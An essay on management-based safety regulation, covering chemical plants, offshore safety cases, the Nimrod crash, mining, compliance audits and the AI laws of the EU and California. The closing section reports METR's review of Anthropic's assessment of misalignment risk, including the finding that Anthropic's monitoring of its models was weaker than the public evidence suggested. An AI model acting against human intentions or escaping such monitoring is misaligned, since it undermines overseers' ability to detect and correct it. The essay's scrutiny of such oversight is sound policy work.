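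Under the OSHA rule, a firm that uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical must analyse what could go wrong in each process. At a plant that unloads chlorine from tankers, for example, engineers might ask what would happen if a hose burst, how many workers the gas could reach and whether hoses had failed before. They would then consider safeguards such as an automatic shut-off valve or a gas alarm. The firm must write procedures for normal work and emergencies, give them to the workers concerned and update them when the process changes. It must certify the procedures every year and audit its compliance every three years. EPA also requires an emergency response plan.

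Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that these rules improved safety practices. Their evidence on accidents is much thinner, consisting of a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997. That period began five years before the OSHA rule and ended only a year after EPA issued its own, so the fall may have started before either rule had any effect. The claims also came from a review of property losses, which might barely reflect a gas leak that injured people but left the plant intact. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not account for other causes.

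Better data would not fully solve the problem, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose each plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion in any year, and a rule halves that risk. Among 100 plants over ten years, the chance of no explosions would be about 37% without the rule and 61% with it, so a decade without an explosion would be quite likely either way.

Studying the whole country gives researchers a larger sample, since the OSHA rule covers more than 25,000 facilities and the EPA rule more than 15,000. But because both rules apply nationwide, there is no similar group of unregulated plants for comparison. Plants below the chemical thresholds are a poor substitute because they usually hold less material that can explode or leak.

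EPA expanded its rule considerably in 2024 and is now trying to reverse much of that expansion. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February, proposed changes to the 2024 amendments, including to the provisions under which firms analyse safer technologies and alternatives. According to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, the proposal aims to reduce the burden on firms and align the rule more closely with OSHA's. The comment period had closed by 7 August, and Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year.

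### Arguing that an oil platform is safe

Britain required more of its offshore oil and gas industry after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 men. Many of them died from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered.

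A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its installation is safe enough to operate. Regulations adopted in 1992 made safety cases compulsory. The operator must identify everything that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a further safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, examines the safety case, and the installation cannot operate until the HSE accepts it.

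In a safety case, an operator might claim that everyone on board could survive a large fire long enough to escape. It could argue that the refuge will keep out smoke for an hour and that evacuation takes 40 minutes, and support this with fire tests, computer models and timed drills. HSE can then question the assumptions, perhaps by asking whether the crew could still reach the lifeboats if the fire blocked the usual route. A HACCP plan also needs evidence for its limits, but a safety case has to connect all the evidence to a conclusion about the whole installation.

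Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations under Key Programme 3 to see how well operators maintained their equipment. Maintenance of the equipment that prevents or contains major accidents varied widely, even between installations run by the same company. HSE also found that senior managers were not making good use of the information they had about the state of their equipment. These operators were all subject to the safety case rules, so having an accepted safety case had not ensured good maintenance. The inspections could not show whether conditions would have been worse under the old rules.

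British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such a disaster would happen once every 25 years on average without safety cases, the chance of none between 1993 and 2026 would still be more than one in four. The industry also gained a new regulator and better equipment after Piper Alpha, and either could have reduced the risk.

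### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can also give people false confidence. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence, should have identified this danger.

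Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod safety case was careless and full of errors, and left many hazards unresolved. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. They used the safety case to document that belief when they should have been testing it.

The review also criticised safety cases across the armed forces. Many were too long and hard to understand, and outside contractors often wrote them with little help from the people who flew or maintained the equipment. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and having the organisation itself write them as far as possible. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that people would not start by assuming the equipment was safe.

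The Nimrod aircraft's safety case is a clear example of paper compliance in a system designed to prevent it. It does not directly test the offshore scheme, because the Ministry of Defence was responsible for both operating the aircraft and accepting the safety case.

### One company's rules at different mines

Even a good plan has to work on site. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied 13 Australian mines owned by two companies. They interviewed 151 people at the mines and 12 corporate managers, and ranked the mines using five years of injury and audit data.

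One company, studied under the pseudonym Minerals Inc, had imposed the same safety standards, audits and reporting system on all its mines. Its overall safety record had improved, but the worst of its five mines in the study still performed twice as badly as the best. Workers at the three lowest-ranked mines deeply distrusted management, partly because of old disputes and accidents that older miners described to new recruits. Some did not report incidents because they feared punishment. Others ignored procedures they thought existed mainly to protect managers.

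The system also relied heavily on deputies, the junior managers who supervise crews underground. Most had come up from the crews and felt torn between their workmates and the company. Supervisors had reprimanded some of them for safety decisions that slowed production. Many therefore did as little as possible with the safety system. Middle managers often saw it as extra paperwork and let overdue safety actions pile up.

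At the second company, Coal Company, much of the distrust was between the mines and head office. The company had let each mine run its own safety system for years and was only beginning to introduce common standards, partly because of new government rules. Many mine managers doubted that head office had the skill or commitment to make the change. One senior executive admitted that he quickly lost interest when reading about safety systems. At one mine, workers had to fill in a safety card before each new job, but said managers would be angry if they took the time to do it.

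The study explains well how a company can have a detailed safety system that its employees barely use. It is less reliable as a measure of harm. The rankings combine injuries with audit scores, so a mine with poor paperwork would rank lower even if its injury rate were average. If workers are afraid to report injuries, a bad mine looks safer than it is, so the real gap could be larger. Distrust may be partly a result of accidents as well as a cause. The researchers and companies deliberately chose both strong and weak mines, so the twofold gap is not an estimate for the industry.

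Similar evidence comes from Tasmania's Beaconsfield gold mine, where a serious accident did happen. Gunningham and Sinclair's *A Cluster of Mistrust* describes the investigation into the collapse there, which found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting beforehand. The coroner also criticised risk assessments done without adequately consulting the workers.

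## How should regulators check a firm's own rules, and do AI laws do so?

Inspectors missed weak hazard plans at meat plants, and miners who feared punishment did not report incidents. In both cases the firm had a safety system, but its overseers could not see how well it worked. The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker took up this problem in *The Open Corporation* (2002), arguing that a firm's internal rules serve the public only if outsiders can examine and challenge them.

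### Parker's case for letting outsiders in

Parker built on the theory of "responsive regulation", which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. They argued that a regulator should start with advice and persuasion, and move up to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally loss of licence only if the firm won't cooperate. They also wanted public interest groups to take part, so that the regulator and the firm could not settle everything between themselves. Parker asked what a large company must be like inside for this to work.

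*From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) looks back on the book and describes three phases. Managers first commit to regulating themselves, then the company acquires the specialised skills it needs, and finally it makes the law's purpose part of its ordinary decisions. Outsiders can influence the company at each phase, and Parker thought they had to keep pressing for it to reach the next one.

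In *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (2006), Parker and Nielsen list minimum requirements for an effective compliance system. A compliance officer needs enough power to set priorities, and the board must keep compliance on its agenda. Staff need a way to take problems to the top without going through their own managers. The company must regularly evaluate the system and discipline people who break its rules. It must also handle complaints so that patterns show. For example, a paint factory might answer one neighbour's complaint about fumes with a letter, but its system should reveal if 30 neighbours complain on days when the same vat is running.

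Parker had practical and democratic reasons for involving outsiders. In one of her examples, a labour regulator lacks the staff to audit every restaurant in a celebrity chef's chain. Employees and unions can expose underpayment, then ask banks, investors and customers to withdraw their support until the chef corrects the accounts. Her democratic reason was that when a regulator and a firm negotiate what compliance means, they are making decisions about other people's safety or wages, and those people should be able to contest the result.

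Checking how firms regulate themselves is still a job that only the state can do. In the chapter *Meta-regulation*, Parker (2002) argues that the law should add a "triple loop" that makes companies evaluate their self-regulation and report on it, so that regulators can judge whether the law is achieving its purpose, such as safe workplaces. For example, a paint factory that finds a leaking vat can repair it and ask why its own checks missed the leak. The third loop requires the factory to report what it learned, so that the regulator can assess whether workers are any safer.

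Critics replied that such laws let businesses avoid the conflict between profit and social values, and so escape accountability. In a later chapter with the same title, *Meta-regulation*, Parker (2007) answers that a law open to this criticism does not meet her criteria. She argues that real meta-regulation must recognise the rights of customers, employees and local communities. This makes her standard clearer but also harder to test, because she can say that any scheme that fails never met it.

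By 2021 Parker thought practice had mostly fallen short. Her theory assumed strong governments, active public interest groups and a credible threat to take away a company's licence, and these were often missing. Regulators and scholars had narrowed meta-regulation to one firm submitting a risk plan and one regulator approving it. She also came to think that checking firms one at a time misses harms that whole markets produce, such as climate change.

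### Approval, inspection and audit

Regulators can review a firm's plan before or after the firm starts using it. Canada and the United States both required fish processors to write HACCP plans for food safety, but when Coglianese and Lazer compared the two countries in 2003, only Canada required the regulator to approve a plan before the firm used it. In the United States, the FDA reviewed plans during inspections, about once a year. An inspector usually examined one product line, and about half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead.

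Coglianese and Lazer attribute the two countries' different choices to resources, since the FDA had far too few staff to approve every plan. The comparison is not evidence that Canadian fish was safer.

Advance approval is most useful when the law is vague about what makes a plan acceptable. The firm learns whether its plan will pass before it spends money, and the regulator can share what it has learned from other plants. But approval takes time, and inspectors still have to visit afterwards. Officials at USDA's two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the HACCP plans in their areas. If plants had to wait that long for approval of every change, they would either keep outdated plans or use new ones that no one had reviewed.

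How often an inspector should visit depends on what needs checking. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator. Clean work surfaces are harder to check, because staff may scrub them only when they expect an inspector. Records can cover the days between visits, but the firm writes them and may leave out anything that could bring a penalty. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes it safer for an employee to reveal a false record.

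A third option is to let firms hire private auditors. Auditors who specialise in one industry may understand its systems better than general inspectors do, and they save the agency money. Even voluntary audits can help an agency decide where to send its own inspectors, because firms that avoid them may be riskier.

An auditor may pass a bad safety plan to keep its client. Suppose a paint factory pays an auditor $20,000 a year and would replace any auditor that rejected its plan. Passing a bad plan carries a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $500,000 in penalties and lost business. The expected cost is $10,000, less than the fee the auditor would lose by rejecting the plan. If the regulator rechecks enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 5%, the expected cost rises to $25,000, and the auditor does better by rejecting the plan. The regulator could also choose the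 factory's auditor. Either way, it has to judge both the factory and the auditor, which takes some of the staff time that private audits were supposed to save.

### What firms do when regulators are watching

Parker and Nielsen tested how seriously firms take their own systems by surveying 999 of the 2,500 largest businesses in Australia. The survey was about competition and consumer law, which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces. The ACCC received 48,724 complaints and inquiries in 2003–04, investigated 634 and took 20 to court. Because it could pursue so few cases, it pressed companies to police themselves. Courts could also impose larger penalties on companies without a working compliance system.

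The survey asked 21 yes-or-no questions about specific parts of such a system. Nearly half the businesses had a quarter or less of them, and only 6.3% had more than three quarters. The parts they did have were mostly the easy ones:

| Part of the compliance system | Businesses that had it |
|---|---|
| A clear system for handling customer complaints | 91% |
| A written policy on complying with this law | 45% |
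| Substantial training on it for new employees | 28% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Systematic outside audits for breaches | 17% |
| An employee disciplined for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

Parker and Nielsen called this "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". The figures largely support them, although the last row is ambiguous because a company with no breaches would have had no one to discipline. The companies also reported on themselves, so the true figures could be lower.

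Businesses that the ACCC had investigated in the previous six years had more of the demanding parts of a compliance system, including training, reporting and discipline, even after the researchers took account of size, industry and attitudes to compliance. Complaint handling was no more common among them, probably because firms need it for commercial reasons anyway. A survey taken at one moment cannot prove that the investigations caused the difference, but lawyers said in interviews that clients tended to upgrade their systems after "a brush with the ACCC" and otherwise didn't want to spend much.

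The study also describes a court case that exposed a weak compliance system. Executives of Wizard, a mortgage company, gave the impression that they had a formal programme and a full-time compliance officer. Cross-examination showed that compliance was only part of one manager's job, and the company never produced the document that supposedly set out the programme. Cross-examination tests such claims thoroughly, but it happens only after something has gone wrong, and very few complaints reach court.

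American evidence suggests that the kind of pressure regulators apply affects whether self-regulation improves compliance. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied self-policing at industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to improve their compliance practices and results if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to improve if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

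This can be reconciled with the Australian finding that investigated companies had fuller systems. Short and Toffel looked at whether conduct improved, while the Australian survey would count training courses and reporting lines, which a company under investigation has good reason to add. Both results make sense if threats lead firms to set up systems and steady surveillance makes them use those systems. The finding on poor compliers is awkward for regulators, because those are the firms they most need to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

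### The proposal to put AI on a leash

Cary Coglianese, who developed the theory of management-based regulation with Lazer, has since applied it to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) argues that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which work like guardrails on a road whose course the regulator already knows. Coglianese and Crum want the law to work more like a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore as long as a person keeps hold of the other end.

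If regulators ban the use of race as a variable in AI models, a model can still discriminate by relying on postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban could stop developers from finding and correcting the bias. A management-based rule would require the developer to look for discrimination wherever it arises. More generally, a firm would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, test it, and keep monitoring it after release. Regulators could examine the records, and the law could require outside audits.

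AI fits Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions because its results are often hard to measure and the technology is varied and changes quickly. Regulators can still set fixed rules where a risk is well understood. For instance, an AI braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, and the law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks about self-harm. Firms with a bad record might need the regulator's approval for their plans.

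Coglianese and Crum support the proposal with evidence from older schemes, citing Bennear on toxic chemicals and Minor and Parrett on fruit juice. Bennear's work is fairly good evidence for planning duties. The juice study is weaker support for a leash, because the juice rule also set a fixed standard for killing pathogens, which Coglianese and Crum call a guardrail.

Coglianese and Crum's account of a fatal crash in Arizona also shows that a safeguard can be in a firm's plan and still fail in practice. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but failed to identify her correctly. The car had a driver whose job was to take over if the system failed, but the driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is possible,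 but the reviewer would also have seen that the plan already included human oversight.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec made a broader objection to this kind of regulation in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). As Parker and Nielsen report, she argued that firms can easily imitate the signs of an effective compliance system, and that courts and regulators struggle to tell the difference. AI may make this worse, because if the technology varies too much for a regulator to write a standard, an auditor will also have trouble saying what a good plan should contain.

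Coglianese and Crum accept part of Krawiec's objection. They warn that firms may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and say that some form of auditing is necessary, but they leave open who should do it and what information the auditor should get. The case for the leash therefore depends heavily on the quality of the checking. The objection doesn't make fixed rules a better choice, since a regulator that can't judge a firm's plan will probably struggle to write a good rule for the same technology.

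### What the AI laws require

Coglianese and Crum explicitly use food, chemical and pollution rules as models. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searches more widely, ranking US federal agencies on measures such as staff expertise, large fines and how often their rules mention risk assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with about twice the score of the next agency, the Federal Reserve. The ranking suggests where to look for lessons, but it doesn't measure whether an agency's rules worked, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues say it isn't an endorsement.

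The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management. This closely resembles HACCP, but the Act is modeled more directly on EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers document their products and assess them against legal requirements before sale. Coglianese and Crum classify the Act's risk-management duty as a leash and its bans on certain uses as guardrails.

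The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, which it regards as posing "systemic risk". California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers all developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every such developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The three sets of duties differ considerably:

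| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans? | The provider, through a quality-management system | The provider, which must assess and reduce systemic risks | Large developers of frontier models |
| Does the plan bind? | Yes, and it must meet the Act's requirements | The duty to reduce risks binds; a voluntary code adds a written framework | Yes, the developer must follow its own framework |
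| Who checks? | Usually the provider before sale, an outside body in some cases, and national authorities afterwards | The European Commission | The state attorney general enforces; no outside audit is compulsory |
| What is public? | A database entry for many systems, but not the full plan | A summary of training content, but not the full risk assessment | The framework and a report on each new frontier model, with redactions |
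| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Those duties include the quality-management system, the part of the Act most like the older schemes, so it has no record to evaluate yet.

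California's law is the more open of the two. Anyone can read a developer's framework and compare it with what the developer does, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. But it sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve. A vague framework is hard to violate, so requiring developers to follow their frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model.

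The EU's requirements are more demanding than SB 53's, and its fines are larger. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined 3% of it, or €300 million, while a single violation of SB 53 costs at most $1 million. The Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but outsiders will often have little to base a complaint on because most of the plans and assessments stay between the provider and the authorities. This is close to the narrow relationship that Parker criticised in 2021. Neither law fully provides her triple loop, in which a firm reports on how well its own system works, the regulator judges the results, and outsiders know enough to object.

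### An outside review of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is an example of closer checking. It examined a conclusion by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July 2026.

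METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A pass-or-fail audit could have recorded a pass and missed the most useful finding, that the reason for reassurance may disappear as models improve.

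METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 mostly requires publication, which alone would not have revealed this.

The arrangement still depends on the company's cooperation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR can publish its criticisms but has no legal power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model.
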